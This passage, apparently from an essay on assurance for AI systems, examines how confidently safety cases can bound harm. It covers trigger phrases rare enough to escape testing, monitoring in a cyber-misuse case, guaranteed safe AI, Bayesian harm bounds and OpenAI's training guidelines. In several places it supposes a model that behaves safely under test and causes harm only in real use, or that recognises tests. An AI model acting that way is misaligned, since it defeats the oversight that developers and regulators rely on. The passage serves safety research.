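The forecasts also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the trend continues beyond the sample. A trigger phrase that makes a model fail every time, but appears in only one query in a million, will probably not appear in a sample of 1,000 queries. The method can warn a developer about failures that become gradually more likely across queries, but it cannot rule out a sudden jump in the probability of failure.

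### Seven claims at 99.3%

Developers who cannot test at the scale of use can still argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that other safeguards would limit the harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses Bloomfield and Rushby's method to examine part of such an argument about cyber misuse. The argument claims that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and they take the model offline within one day after that.

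Each subclaim needed evidence and a side-claim that justified using that evidence. A further side-claim linked the three subclaims to the conclusion, making seven components in total. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion, the assessor needed 99.286% confidence in each component if she added up the doubts, or 99.270% if she multiplied the confidences.

The two methods agree because the doubts are small. If each component has doubt *x*, multiplying gives

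(1 − *x*)<sup>7</sup> = 1 − 7*x* + 21*x*² − …,

while adding the doubts gives 1 − 7*x*. For *x* = 0.0073, the term 21*x*² is only about 0.001. The methods diverge when the doubts are large. With Barrett and colleagues' illustrative values, between 0.6 and 0.9 for each component, multiplication gives a confidence of 0.17 and adding the doubts gives zero.

Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be extremely difficult to justify for claims about future attackers and untried procedures. To get more reproducible probabilities, they use language models as a panel of experts that revise their estimates over several rounds. Reproducibility would help reviewers, but models trained on similar data could repeatedly make the same mistake.

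Barrett and colleagues caution that their result depends on an argument in which every component must hold. If two diverse arguments supported one component, and the doubts about them were independent, 91.5% confidence in each argument would be enough to reach the required 99.3%. They also note that the same budget, team and research may affect all three subclaims. They list independence as an assumption of both methods, although adding the doubts together does not require it.

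Monitoring is the hardest of the seven components to support with evidence. The safety case relies on it because nobody can test in advance for attacks nobody has imagined. But without a fair sample of such attacks, the assessor would have to set the monitor's miss rate to 1 in the earlier bound for wholly new demands.

### Proposals for a bound on harm

A research programme called guaranteed safe AI would replace much of the testing with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose doing this with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Dalrymple's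 Safeguarded AI programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency plans to express uncertainty in the world model with sets of probability distributions.

This approach can therefore give an interval for the probability of harm. The interval is valid only if the set contains a correct description of the world and the specification covers the harms that matter. Engineers can write down much of the physics of a power grid, but they have no comparable equations for how millions of people will respond to a chatbot's advice.

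Data can help the assessor choose the set. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied bounds of this kind, taking the worst case over theories that remain plausible. In one simple version, the assessor starts with a prior over many theories and keeps each one whose probability is at least 5% of its original value. She drops the true theory only if the prior-weighted average of all the theories gives the data more than 20 times the probability that the true theory gives. The chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long she collects data. So if the true theory was on her original list, the highest probability of harm among the theories she keeps is a bound with 95% confidence.

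If the list includes a theory that the model behaves safely in every test and causes harm only in real use, the rule never discards it, because it predicts the test results at least as well as the theory that the model is always safe. The bound therefore stays at the probability of harm that the first theory gives. Removing that theory would lower the bound, but only by assuming that the model's behaviour does not change in this way.

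Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose estimating risk continually while a system runs. Their model predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates of three hidden risk states, one each for the system's datasets, hardware and algorithms. It can then restrict the component that seems responsible. For each component, the model produces a probability distribution summarised by a Gaussian, from which an assessor could calculate an interval.

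That interval would come from a single probabilistic model, not from the worst case over a set. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, the severity of each outcome times its probability, but their method infers risk ratings from behaviour without observing the harm or these probabilities. They acknowledge that splitting the total risk among three components is an operational choice, and that behaviour alone may not be enough to identify each component's contribution. Their theorems on staying within a risk budget depend on stated assumptions. A bound on actual harm would also require showing how the ratings correspond to harm. If a system behaves as predicted until its first serious failure, the method gives little warning of that failure.

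In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover training but not deployment. They recommend live monitoring that catches most misaligned actions, tamper-proof records of what agents do, and blocking training if models recognise tests more often than a set limit.

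These practices do not give an interval for the probability of harm, but some could supply inputs for one. The monitoring requirement corresponds to *h* in the bound on subversion, and the limit on test recognition corresponds to *a* in the table. The developer would still have to show that the measured rates hold for behaviour nobody planted or anticipated.

By November, OpenAI was using safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from sandboxed research to internal use and then to external release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A safe record inside the company supports a release only as far as the assessor can justify her confidence that outside use is no riskier, as with a vehicle moving to a second city. Some outside users will deliberately try to make the model fail.

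Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He expects unprincipled judgements and commercial pressure to turn safety cases into stamps of approval. Requiring an interval would force a developer to state and defend a value of δ, though it would not remove the commercial pressure. If the only defensible value of δ is 1, the upper bound is also 1, and a regulator could not cite the tests as the reason for approving the model.
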